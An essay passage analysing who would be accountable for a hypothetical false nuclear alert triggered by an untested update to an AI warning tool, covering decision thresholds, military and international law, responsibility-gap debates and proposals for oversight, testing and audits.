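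An adversary's satellites detect the movement, and its leaders raise the readiness of their own forces. Within an hour, American staff work out that the object was a foreign rocket carrying a satellite, and that its owners had announced the launch a week earlier. Both sides stand down after two days, and no one dies.

Investigators trace the error to a software update that the vendor sent 11 days before the alert. The update changed how the tool read launch announcements and caused it to miss those in one common format. The technical unit was supposed to test the update on past launches before installing it, but the head of the unit waived the test because the only test computer was busy and headquarters wanted the update in place before an exercise. The old version would have matched the rocket to its announcement and given no warning.

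| Party | What they did | What they knew or could easily have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Described the update as minor | It changed how the tool read launch announcements |
| Headquarters staff | Set the deadline | The unit had only one test computer |
| Head of the technical unit | Waived the replay | Nobody had tested the new version |
| Watch officer | Passed on the figure and the advice | He had seen no sensor data |
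| Commander | Raised readiness | Nobody had told him what the radars saw |

A similar mistake has happened without AI. In January 1995, Russian warning crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, although Norway had announced the launch in advance.

### A bad outcome and a good decision

An inquiry could easily judge the general's decision to be bad just because the outcome was bad. In 1988 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rate the same decision, made on the same information, as worse when the result is bad. The investigators would know from the start that the rocket was harmless, but the general did not know that when making the decision.

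A simple formula helps to judge the decision on what he knew. Let *p* be the chance that an attack is under way. Let *F* be the cost of a needless alert, and *M* the extra loss if a real attack catches the bombers unready. If the general raises readiness, he pays *F* only when there is no attack, so his expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If he does nothing, he pays *M* only when the attack is real, so his expected cost is *pM*. Raising readiness is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as:

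*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that missing an attack is 50 times as bad as a needless alert, so *F* is 1 and *M* is 50. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. At 9 percent, the expected harm from the alert is 0.91 and the expected harm from doing nothing is 4.5. On these figures the general was right to raise readiness, even though most such alerts would be needless.

The same formula shows why a launch needs much stronger evidence. *AI In The Line Of Fire*, an article on AI and tactical nuclear weapons, imagines a president whose AI adviser recommends a demonstration strike, with a "73.7% projected deterrence effectiveness" and a 14.2 percent risk of escalation. It then asks whether military leaders should act if an AI puts the chance of a second enemy nuclear strike at 70 percent. If a needless launch were rated 1,000 on the scale used above and *M* were still 50, the threshold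 would be about 95 percent, so a 70 percent chance would be too low to justify a launch.

The general could also have called the office that tracks announced launches before acting, which would have settled the matter in about a minute. If *D* is the loss a one-minute delay would cause in a real attack, the expected loss from waiting is 0.09*D*, compared with 0.91 from an immediate alert. Waiting is better as long as *D* is below about 10, a fifth of the loss from missing the attack completely. *D* is probably below that if the bombers have ten minutes to escape, but probably not if they have three.

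The formula is weak because it takes *p* as given, and in this case *p* was wrong. The true chance of attack that night was far below 2 percent, so a general with accurate information would have left the bombers where they were. Filler warns in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that such a forecast reduces many possible futures to one seemingly objective number, which makes pre-emptive action look like routine risk management. The general's decision can be defended only if he had no good reason to doubt the 9 percent estimate.

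### How provocation changes the threshold

So far *F* has covered only fuel, wear on the aircraft and the risk of accidents, but it should also include the adversary's reaction. Suppose a needless alert has a probability *q* of provoking a war that would not otherwise have happened, and the loss from that war is 1,000. *F* is then 1 + 1,000*q*. *M* is much smaller than 1,000 because it counts only the extra losses from having unready bombers in a war that would happen anyway.

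| Chance that a needless alert provokes war | Cost of a needless alert (*F*) | Threshold for raising readiness | Is 9 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2.0% | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3.8% | Yes |
| 1 in 250 | 5 | 9.1% | Just short |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 18.0% | No |

The general's order is therefore clearly right if the risk of provoking war is one in 1,000 and clearly wrong if it is one in 100. Nobody can estimate that risk precisely enough to distinguish between the two. After 40 years, and with many of the documents available, historians still disagree about how close the Soviet reaction to Able Archer came to escalating further.

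The general might have avoided part of the problem by choosing a less visible measure. In June 1980 SAC's commander had the engines shut down but kept the crews on board, which left less for a Soviet satellite to see. A measure like that lowers *F* while keeping much of the protection. The tool in the hypothetical case recommended a readiness level, which combines many measures, and the general adopted all of them.

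If the tool only reported a 9 percent chance of attack, the general would decide whether that was enough to justify an alert. Because it also recommends an alert, it must contain a threshold, and therefore an assumption about how bad a false alert would be. If the vendor's engineers set the threshold at 2 percent, they made a judgement they are poorly placed to make about how a foreign government would react to American bombers moving at night. The general should make that judgement and answer for it, but he can do so only if someone has told him that the threshold exists.

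### The commander

Devitt (2022), who studies the ethics of military AI, argues that someone misinformed by others is not to blame unless his own actions kept him from learning the truth. That mostly favours the general, who asked about the radars and got a misleading answer, though he was at fault for accepting a vague answer to a precise question.

Simpson, in *AlphaGo’s Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, would excuse him more completely. The program AlphaGo played Move 37 in a 2016 match at the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Expert commentators found it baffling, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Simpson expects military AI to give advice that is just as good and just as hard for people to evaluate. A commander can know only how reliable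 the system is in general, and establishing that is the job of the people who tested and approved it. Simpson argues that a commander who uses the system as instructed escapes blame for a bad result but also can't claim praise for a good one.

Go is a weak comparison for nuclear alerts. A later version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself, and each game had a clear result. No tool for recommending nuclear alerts could build such a record, and Simpson concedes that exercises are a poor guide because the real enemy does not take part. The advice in the hypothetical case was also quite ordinary. The general only needed to find out what the sensors had detected, not to understand a brilliant plan.

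Simpson's argument is more useful for identifying who should be blamed instead. It excuses a commander who relies on an approved system, and the general had no way of knowing that the new version had been installed without its test. The people who installed it did know, so they can't use the same excuse.

Filler takes nearly the opposite view, that responsibility follows authority. His example is a Navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through negligence. She loses her command because she was responsible for having a crew that could sail safely without her. Filler also thinks that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. By this standard, the general has to explain why he didn't press the officer about the radars and whether his command routinely skipped tests.

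American military law is more forgiving than Filler. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, an officer is guilty of dereliction of duty if he had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and failed to perform it, either deliberately or through neglect. An honest misjudgement is not dereliction. The general could argue that the tool reported 9 percent, well above the threshold of 2 percent. That defence would be weak if his command's rules required two kinds of sensor to agree before any alert, as some specialists believe American procedures do, because he would then have neglected a definite duty.

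A superior can also remove a commander without accusing him of an offence. The most important precedent is from June 2008, when Defense Secretary Robert Gates forced out the Air Force's civilian secretary, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley. In August 2007 a B-52 bomber had flown from North Dakota to Louisiana with six cruise missiles that its crew did not know were nuclear-armed, and nobody realised for about a day and a half that the warheads were missing from storage. In March 2008 the Pentagon disclosed that the military had sent Taiwan fuse assemblies for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries. Admiral Kirkland Donald, who investigated the shipment, found that the Air Force's nuclear standards had been slipping for years and that its leaders had not corrected this.

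Neither failure hurt anyone, and neither Wynne nor Moseley had handled a weapon. Both men had clashed with Gates over fighter aircraft and drones, so the nuclear failures may not have been the only reason he dismissed them, although Gates said they were. Still, the dismissals show that a nuclear mistake can end the careers of very senior people even without any deaths, lawsuit or crime. No similar dismissals are known to have followed the NORAD alarms. One likely reason is that the later failures broke clear rules about keeping track of weapons, while a faulty chip looked like bad luck.

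The hypothetical alert involves both. The general made a judgement under pressure in three minutes, which superiors tend to forgive, but waiving the test was a breach of procedure. If waiving tests had become a habit, the 2008 dismissals suggest that whoever had let it continue would be more likely to be dismissed than whoever was on duty that night.

### The technical staff and the vendor

The head of the technical unit is the easiest person to blame. He knew the replay was required and that he had not done it. If he is a military officer, he could be charged with dereliction, and the case would be stronger than any against the general. His defence would be that headquarters gave him a deadline and one computer. The strength of that defence depends on whether he told headquarters what he was skipping. If he did and they insisted, most of the blame moves to them. If he stayed silent, they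 can say they assumed he had run the test.

The head of the unit has more to answer for because the fault was an ordinary one that the required test would have caught. Other faults are harder to find. Devitt describes a model trained to predict serious covid-19 from medical scans. Its training data mixed scans of patients who were standing with scans of sicker patients who were lying down, so the model learned to treat lying down as a sign of severe illness. It would have done well when tested on more scans of the same kind. If the warning tool had passed every required test and then failed in this way, the head of the unit would have had little to answer for.

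The watch officer deserves the least blame. He could not see the sensor data, and his job was to pass on the tool's output. His answer about the radars was careless, but he may well have believed it, because the tool's screen did not distinguish between radars that had detected nothing and radars that had not yet searched. The people who designed and approved the display should answer for that fault. The officer is still likely to be blamed. Devitt expects society to punish operators after an incident because it wants someone to be accountable, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems face little scrutiny. She calls such operators "cooked apples", good people whom the military has put in an impossible position.

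The vendor's main fault was calling the update minor. A company that changes how a warning tool recognises harmless launches should know that the change could cause a false warning. The vendor could correctly reply that the contract made testing the military's job and that the required replay would have caught the problem. But the head of the unit might not have waived the replay if the vendor had described the change accurately.

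No one suffered an injury to sue over, so a lawsuit is unlikely and the contractor defences in *Boyle* and *Koohi* would probably never come up. As the customer, however, the government can withhold payment, end the contract or bar the vendor from future ones. Under the False Claims Act it can also recover three times its losses from a vendor that knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim for payment. The Act would not cover an optimistic description of an update, but it might cover billing for tests the vendor had not run.

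On these facts, the head of the unit and the headquarters staff who set the deadline should answer for most of what went wrong, and the vendor for much of the rest. The general should have to explain why one question was never asked. In practice, the general could easily be blamed most and the unit head and headquarters staff least, because the general's decision is the one newspapers would report.

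### Why command responsibility rarely applies

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, defines command responsibility for that court. It covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control only if the crimes result from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

The general cannot be liable for failing to prevent crimes, however careless he was, because his subordinates committed none that the court can try. It can try only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, and moving bombers between airfields is none of these. The tool's error does not change this, since software is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because Britain and France are the only nuclear-armed states that have joined the court.

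The doctrine may be more useful as a standard of care. According to Devitt, Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021) defines meaningful human control as the control a commander needs to meet his duty to prevent violations by his forces. The commander has to understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits before he uses it. In an alert, he would have to know what data a warning tool has and lacks when it makes a recommendation. The general did not know that, and nobody had trained him to ask.

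Suppose the alert did lead to violence, and on the second day an American pilot shot down an adversary's patrol aircraft, honestly believing it was a bomber on its way to attack. The pilot has probably not committed a war crime, because a mistake of fact is an excuse under Article 32 if it means the person lacked the required intent. Command responsibility would then fail again, because it requires a crime by the pilot. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, explains that accidents with military AI generally fall outside the definition of war crimes when nobody intended or knew of the harm. She expects the law to focus more on what risks people could have foreseen and whether they failed to supervise the system. The waived replay would matter a great deal under that approach.

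An honest mistake is a weaker defence for a government than for a pilot. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s. It held that the test of whether force was necessary for self-defence is "strict and objective", which leaves little room for what a government sincerely believed. Some lawyers still argue that a reasonable mistake should count in a state's favour. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) concludes that a state remains responsible for what its autonomous weapons do, because a commander authorised their use. The case for holding the state responsible is even simpler when a human pilot fired. The United States might therefore owe compensation for a shootdown even though no American could be convicted for it.

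The adversary's leaders might also see the bombers moving, mistakenly conclude that an attack was coming and strike first. They would claim self-defence as well, and their claim would be more believable because the bombers really were moving. The general would then have helped to start a war because of a satellite launch, without committing any crime the court could try him for.

### The dispute over a responsibility gap

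Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot itself would end up in court if an autonomous weapon broke the law. Some philosophers think none of them could fairly be held responsible. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied Andreas Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap to autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmer could not foresee what the weapon would choose, the commander did not make that choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. He concluded that using such weapons in war would be wrong, because someone must be answerable for each death.

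*The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of this debate, distinguishes easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the weapon to commit a crime, for example by programming it to attack civilians. In a hard case, the weapon causes harm although no one acted intentionally or carelessly. A responsibility gap can arise only in a hard case. The hypothetical alert is not one, since at least one person was careless. It is closer to the problem of many hands, but the resemblance is limited because the separate contributions are fairly clear.

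The alert would become a hard case if the unit had run the full replay, the new version had passed, and the rocket's owners had used a format that no one had seen before. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015), as Oimann describes it, would treat this as an accident. It compares an autonomous weapon to a bridge. Engineers must build the bridge to withstand certain conditions, and someone is responsible if it falls under them. If a once-in-a-century storm destroys it, and society had reasonably decided not to pay for protection against such storms, perhaps nobody is to blame.

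This is persuasive, but it depends on someone having set the standard openly, as societies do for bridges with building codes. The tolerable rate of false alerts for a nuclear warning tool would probably be a secret number in a contract, and the foreign population that might suffer from an error would have had no say in it.

Heller (2023), a professor of international law, replies that warfare between humans already has a responsibility gap. A soldier who attacks a civilian vehicle after mistaking it for a tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller therefore thinks a gap created by autonomous weapons should worry people only if it is larger than the existing one. The NORAD alarms support his argument, since nobody seems to have been punished for them even though no learning machine was involved.

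*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) later turns the argument into a general test, under which a military may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it would obey the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers. A similar test for a warning tool would be whether crews who use it make fewer mistakes than crews who do not. That is a sensible way to decide whether to buy the tool, but it does not settle who is accountable when the tool fails. Even if the tool halved the number of false alerts, someone would still have to answer for the rest.

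Bo accepts that the gap already exists but doesn't think anyone has to tolerate it. She thinks it persists partly because the law targets intended harm and partly because governments lack the will to address unintended harm. She also rejects the comparison between human error and machine error, because the two are now so hard to separate. In the hypothetical case, the tool missed an announcement because people had changed the tool and not tested it, and the general misread the tool because a person had described it badly. Classing the mistake as either the AI's or the general's would be arbitrary.

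Bo's most useful evidence comes from Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who study bombing. They describe how everyone involved in a strike that kills civilians can sincerely think that someone else was at fault. The person who estimated the casualties felt pressure from the commander, and the commander trusted the estimate. An AI tool adds more people for the others to blame. Bo also notes that studies of some aviation accidents found that pilots still took the blame even as automated systems took over more of the flying. So AI could make it easier for most people to avoid blame while shifting more of it to the operator nearest to the failure.

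Filler denies that AI creates an accountability gap. If nobody answers for a mistake, he argues, an institution either chose to let them off or neglected to hold them to account. He thinks AI could even make accountability clearer, because a computer can record what information it had and which options it rejected, while decisions people make under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. In the hypothetical case, a good log would include the version number, the missing radar data and the three minutes that passed before the officer forwarded the warning. Without it, the inquiry would have to rely on the memories of people who might want to protect their careers.

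Filler notes that being able to trace a decision is not the same as holding someone accountable for it. Oimann makes this point in response to a similar claim by the lawyer Dan Saxon, that recording systems on autonomous drones might make it easier to establish criminal responsibility. She argues that a recording can identify what caused the harm, but whether it is fair to blame someone is a moral question. Here, even if the log proved that the waived replay caused the false alert, it could not show whether the head of the unit had any real choice.

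Such logs are also biased, because the tool records what operators do on its screens but not the meeting at which someone decided to pay for only one test computer. The Aegis tapes had the same limitation. They captured what the crew of the Vincennes did but not the reasons for the task force's directives. More detailed logs could therefore make accountability clearer for junior staff but not for anyone above them.

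### Which arguments survive when a person decides

Matthias and Sparrow's argument is much weaker when a general has to approve the alert, because it concerns machines that act without anyone's control, and here a person with the authority to refuse said yes. It still applies when the approval is only a formality. Simpson imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a ship's defences fire at 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds. She is in the loop, but he thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for the system's mistakes. The watch officer's position is fairly close to hers, but the general's is not, because he could have made a phone call before approving the alert.

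Heller's comparison with human warfare still holds because it never depended on the machine acting alone. He also warns that officers can trust a machine too little as well as too much, and ignore accurate advice. People who want strict punishment should take this seriously, because if superiors dismissed every commander who ordered a needless alert, later commanders would demand more certainty before acting. On the figures above, a commander who waited until an attack was 50 percent likely would be making a far worse mistake than ordering a needless alert.

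Heller's conclusion that people should be out of the loop wherever machines are trustworthy is much less convincing for alerts. He is writing about tasks that have a correct answer, such as telling a tank from a truck. A perfectly accurate detector would show the general whether missiles were coming, but in a slower political crisis someone would still have to decide how much risk of provoking the other side was worth taking to protect his bombers, and defend that decision afterwards.

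Bo's argument holds up best because it addresses this arrangement, in which a person approves a machine's advice. The general's signature makes him easier to identify, but it does not separate his error from the vendor's or the technical unit's. An inquiry that stopped at the signature would satisfy every official promise of human control but leave the faulty update in place.

Filler's argument holds only if somebody outside the general's command can read the logs and act on them. After the Minab strike, the Pentagon held back a nearly finished report for months, and no log could have prevented that. The records of a nuclear alert would be even more secret. They might show exactly who waived the test, but the only people allowed to read them might be the officers who had asked that person to hurry.

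## Proposals to assign responsibility before an alert

An inquiry into a false nuclear alert would probably have to rely on incomplete records and on witnesses with careers to protect. Several recent proposals would leave less for an inquiry to establish by deciding who answers for an AI tool before anyone relies on it. They identify people and duties fairly well, but are much weaker on who could demand an explanation from those people and impose consequences, which accountability in the strict sense requires.

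Most of the proposals concern autonomous weapons or decisions to go to war, so they need some adapting for nuclear alerts. One way to test them is to ask what they would have changed in the hypothetical false alert, in which a technical unit installed an untested update, a watch officer gave a misleading answer about the radars, and a general moved his bombers.

### The people between the developer and the commander

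*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) divides the people involved with a military AI system into developers, integrators and users. The three researchers think integrators get too little attention because nobody notices them while things go well. When something fails, people tend to blame a design fault or a user's error, although the problem may be how integrators fitted a sound product into an organisation.

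Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when American codebreakers suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant the island of Midway. The Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. Müller and colleagues think better-trained users would have varied their codewords, and they don't blame the mathematics of the cipher.

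Integrators of military AI have to understand both developers and users, who know little about each other's work. Müller and colleagues list questions for all three groups under ten headings, from whether to supply or use the system at all to what to do when it fails, and rate how well each group usually handles them. They rate developers as weak on the purpose and politics of a system, users as weak on understanding its output, and both developers and integrators as weak on planning for failure. The ratings are informed opinion, based on the authors' experience of advising mathematicians and AI specialists.

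The paper recommends compulsory training for integrators, minimum standards for their work, accountability rules, and regular discussions with users while the system is in service. In the hypothetical case, the head of the technical unit was the integrator. A compulsory discussion of the update would have given him a chance to tell the general's staff that nobody had tested it. An integrator who regularly talked to watch officers might also have noticed that their screen was misleading about the radars.

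Müller and colleagues acknowledge that powerful users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who work as outside consultants. Integrators who expect this may keep quiet. Headquarters had that kind of power over the technical unit when it set the deadline. A minimum standard would have given the head of the unit a reason to refuse, but the paper does not say who would have supported him. He would have needed the authority to block an installation and some protection if he used that authority.

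They also point out that nobody can tell afterwards whether advice to start a war was right, because nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. This worry matters less for alerts, because a false alert is usually much easier to recognise. American staff in the hypothetical case identified the rocket within an hour, so a military could keep a record of a warning tool's mistakes and expect the integrator to explain them.

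Conn and co-authors (2025) propose making named people responsible from the first stage of design. That would cover choices such as the threshold at which a tool recommends an alert. The general did not know that his tool used such a threshold. If someone had needed to sign for it, that person might have asked whether an engineer should be setting it. But officers change jobs every few years, and warning systems stay in service for decades, so each signer would have to formally hand the responsibility to a successor.

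### A body that answers for the machine

Sienknecht's *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* addresses the part of a decision that comes from the software. A machine is not a moral agent, and its opacity and the number of people involved make it hard to attribute its output to any one person. Under "proxy responsibility", someone else agrees to answer for the machine's output. Sienknecht suggests adding an AI oversight body to the decision process so that individuals can take on this role. The motive, according to *The Prospect of Proxy Responsibility* (2024), is that using lethal force would be unacceptable if nobody could be blamed for wrongdoing.

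Proxy responsibility is most useful when nobody has been careless, for example if a fully tested update had failed on an announcement in an unfamiliar format. The oversight body would still have to explain the error and get it fixed. The idea is riskier in the original case, where several people were at fault, because the vendor and the head of the unit could both say that the body had accepted responsibility for the tool's output. The oversight body should therefore be accountable in addition to them.

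An oversight body could do very little in the three minutes before the general's decision, so its influence would come from approving the tool and its updates. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats such work as a responsibility that people take on in advance, and warns against "oversight theatre", in which they follow the procedures without really overseeing the system. If people cannot properly oversee a system, they should defer its use. Deferring the update would have kept the old version running and prevented the false warning.

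This also suggests that it would be unfair to make the body's members answer for a tool they could neither inspect nor stop, because that would put them in a moral crumple zone themselves.

### Limits that a commander signs in advance

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast or too slowly for people to supervise. The idea comes from medicine, where patients since the 1970s have signed directives refusing treatments such as tube feeding, in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and operational experts, slowing down fast events so that everyone could follow them. The commander would then sign a document authorising certain actions and accepting responsibility for them.

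The directive would describe the system's weaknesses, the conditions that suit it, the missions it may carry out and the commander's attitude to risk. It would distinguish the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, and provide for records that a later review could use. More senior commanders would have to understand the main decision points and accept ultimate responsibility, but they would not need to know every detail.

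Devitt's directive is for machines that act, whereas the hypothetical tool gave advice and the general acted on it. But he also had very little time, and the same method would have let him make some of the hard choices beforehand. A directive for a warning tool might contain rules like these:

1. Any update suspends the directive until the unit has tested the new version and the commander has signed again.
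2. The watch officer must report which sensors have searched for the object and what each one found.
3. If only one kind of sensor has detected the object, the commander checks for announced launches, if time allows, and avoids measures that an adversary can easily see.

The first rule would have stopped the update, the second would have corrected the watch officer's report, and the third would probably have kept the bombers where they were. No other proposal addresses all three steps as directly. The second rule would also help more generally with the "false confidence" that AI may create when it combines many sources into one picture. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* repeats Shanahan's warning about this problem.

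The quality of a directive depends on the judgement of the people who write it. SAC's standing instructions in June 1980 were also decided in advance, but they were bad. The revised instructions, which required better evidence, were much closer to what Devitt proposes.

Devitt also reports considerable evidence that medical directives often fail to change the outcomes that matter. Illnesses rarely follow the scenarios that patients and doctors discussed. She replies that a military can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will not change. Her reply is less convincing for an alert, because the political situation can change even if the machine does not. A rule that suits a quiet night, when most alarms are false, could be disastrous in a severe crisis. The commander would need different rules for each, and someone would have to decide when to switch.

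The signature would not always bind the commander. Devitt argues that misleading or insufficient information undermines a directive's validity, just as it undermines a patient's consent. If a general signed again because the vendor called its update minor, he could reasonably say he had not agreed to what the update did. The vendor would then bear most of the blame, which seems right.

### Tests, reviews and audits

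The institutional proposals would give most of the work to government offices and outside reviewers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, a policy fellow proposes a standard method for assessing AI in NC3. STRATCOM, several Pentagon offices and the agency that maintains American warheads would write it, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's chief AI office would apply it. Testers would measure how often a model confidently gives false information, stage attacks on it, and observe operators who were tired, distracted or under pressure. The proposal does not seem to duplicate existing rules, since *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, still described an urgent need for such standards.

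The Federation of American Scientists' later report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), draws on a meeting of more than 60 specialists. It lists policy options for discussion, which the participants did not necessarily endorse. One is to test people and software together under realistic conditions, including for false alarms and for changes in the model's behaviour over time. Another is to require a new review, tests and approval before a support tool takes on a more sensitive function. Under that rule, if the hypothetical tool had at first only combined data, officials would have had to decide separately whether it should recommend readiness levels.

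Isabelle Williams argues for a broader check, the fail-safe review, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026). These reviews are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country protects its nuclear systems against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Williams thinks AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that people can test them adequately. She also observes that developers of advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. Müller and colleagues want integrators to close this gap.

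In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, written for the Arms Control Association, Kimball (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states should require their military officials to report regularly on AI tools in nuclear operations and on efforts to reduce the risks. Independent auditors would check compliance with best practice. He also suggests talks on automated "firebreaks" to prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

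These proposals would have affected the hypothetical alert in different ways:

| Proposal | Untested update | Watch officer's report | Commander's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Little effect, unless testers repeat the assessment for every update | Probably clearer, after tests with tired operators | Little effect |
| Tests of the whole team, and approval for new functions | Less likely, if the rules cover updates | Probably clearer | Different, if officials had not let the tool recommend an alert |
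| Fail-safe review | Less likely, if reviewers had noticed that the unit had only one test computer | Perhaps clearer | Little effect |
| Regular reports and audits | Less likely, if the unit had to report waived tests | Little effect | Little effect |

Periodic reviews can miss recent changes. The vendor sent its update 11 days before the alert, so an annual audit would probably have missed it. Reviewers are more likely to find long-standing weaknesses, such as a shortage of test equipment or a habit of waiving tests. NORAD's staff already knew in 1979 that they lacked a test computer, so an independent reviewer would have helped only if officials had been required to act on the findings, or at least to explain in writing why they had not.

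Enforcement is the least developed part of these proposals. Under the risk framework, STRATCOM would help to write the rules, apply them and use the tools, so its staff would partly be judging themselves. The fellow also recommends adding two technical offices to the council that coordinates American nuclear weapons programmes, which would bring in more expertise but no outside reviewer. Kimball does not say who would receive the reports or what would happen after an unfavourable one.

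The most practical penalty may be to suspend the tool. If an auditor found that a unit had skipped a test, the auditor could order the unit to return to the previous version until it had run the test. Nobody would need to prove guilt, and the people who wanted the update would have a strong reason to make time for testing. Suspension would be harder if crews could no longer work without the tool, so the military would have to keep an older system ready and train people to use it.

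### Secrecy and scapegoats

Governments will object that outsiders cannot review nuclear warning systems without learning secrets that would help an enemy. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) partly answers this objection by noting that democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified material. The paper, which is mainly about autonomous attacks, also warns that a commander may authorise a system long before it acts and then claim not to have known what it would do. A signed record makes that claim harder to sustain, but the law of state responsibility does not require states to share the record with a legislature, an independent body or the public.

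The history of the NORAD alarms suggests that the objection about secrecy is exaggerated. Hart and Goldwater questioned officers about one of the most secret systems in the country and published a useful report within months. Congress's auditors later examined the computers and the contracts. Parts of the record remain classified.

Access is of limited use, however, if officials can decide when an investigation is finished, as they can with the Minab report. A deadline that ran from the day of a false nuclear alert would be much harder to evade. The first report could be incomplete and classified if it went to someone outside the chain of command.

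Another worry is that signatures will produce scapegoats. Müller and colleagues observe that people now tend to blame the developer or the user. A signed form might just add the integrator. Petrov was officially reprimanded over a logbook, which shows how paperwork can give superiors a pretext. The head of the technical unit would be especially exposed. If headquarters left him no real alternative, he might sign a form stating that the update was ready, and the form would then be the best evidence against him.

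Devitt argues that responsibility requires freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the ability to act. A signature given without these should count for little. The form could record what the signer had asked for and who had refused it. If the head of the unit had written that he needed another day on the test computer, and a named officer at headquarters had signed the refusal, the record would have protected him and exposed the refusal, which was the more important decision. Others could still pressure him not to write the request down, so he would also need a way to report the problem outside his own command.

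### Fear of blame, and rivals who do nothing

Accountability could also delay a true warning. Devitt notes that people who can't keep up with a machine may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, because they don't want to be blamed. She also cites research that found information about uncertainty can delay decisions.

In the hypothetical case, a missed attack was 50 times as bad as a needless alert, so the general's threshold was about 2 percent. If he were so worried about his career that he treated a needless alert as ten times as bad as it is, his threshold would rise to 10 ÷ (10 + 50), or about 17 percent. He would then leave the bombers unready at a 9 percent chance of attack.

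This is a good reason not to punish officers merely because a warning turned out to be false, but a much weaker reason to excuse the people who acted earlier. The vendor described the update and the unit waived the test within the 11 days before the alert, when there was no emergency. More care at that stage would not have delayed the warning. Even the general could answer for his method instead of the result, by explaining whether he had asked what the sensors had detected and whether he had had time to make a phone call. The research Devitt cites also found that people who practise with uncertain information can decide faster under pressure.

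Some delay may be desirable anyway. One speaker at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that slow human communication between governments can calm a crisis. That argument fits an alert that grows out of a political dispute, but not one in which bombers have ten minutes to escape.

The remaining objection is that rivals may not adopt similar rules. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, considers a common framework for the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT difficult but essential. One obstacle is that a government investing heavily in these tools may deny the risks to keep public support. The specialists at the 2026 meeting doubted that countries could copy the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and preferred to start with narrower agreements, shared definitions and regular talks between experts. Kimball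 complains that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained discussions even on how to put human control into practice.

Action has some support across rival blocs. In February 2026 five organisations, including China's Grandview Institution, issued a joint statement on fail-safe measures, published by the European Leadership Network as *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). It mentions the danger of AI in attack warning. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (2026), another signatory, published the passage urging all nuclear-armed states to act immediately rather than wait for more peaceful times. These are private organisations, so their agreement does not commit any government.

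Many of the proposals would help a country even if its rivals did not adopt them. A country that tests its warning software has fewer false alerts, whatever its rivals do, and a false alert that provokes an adversary is dangerous to both sides. Reciprocity matters more for measures that could put a country at a military disadvantage. Publishing a tool's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them, and a rule that delayed bombers could leave them vulnerable to an attacker with no such rule. A government could therefore begin with private testing and audits, and negotiate over the rest. It would still be at risk from a rival's untested tool, which might classify a harmless American rocket as an attack.
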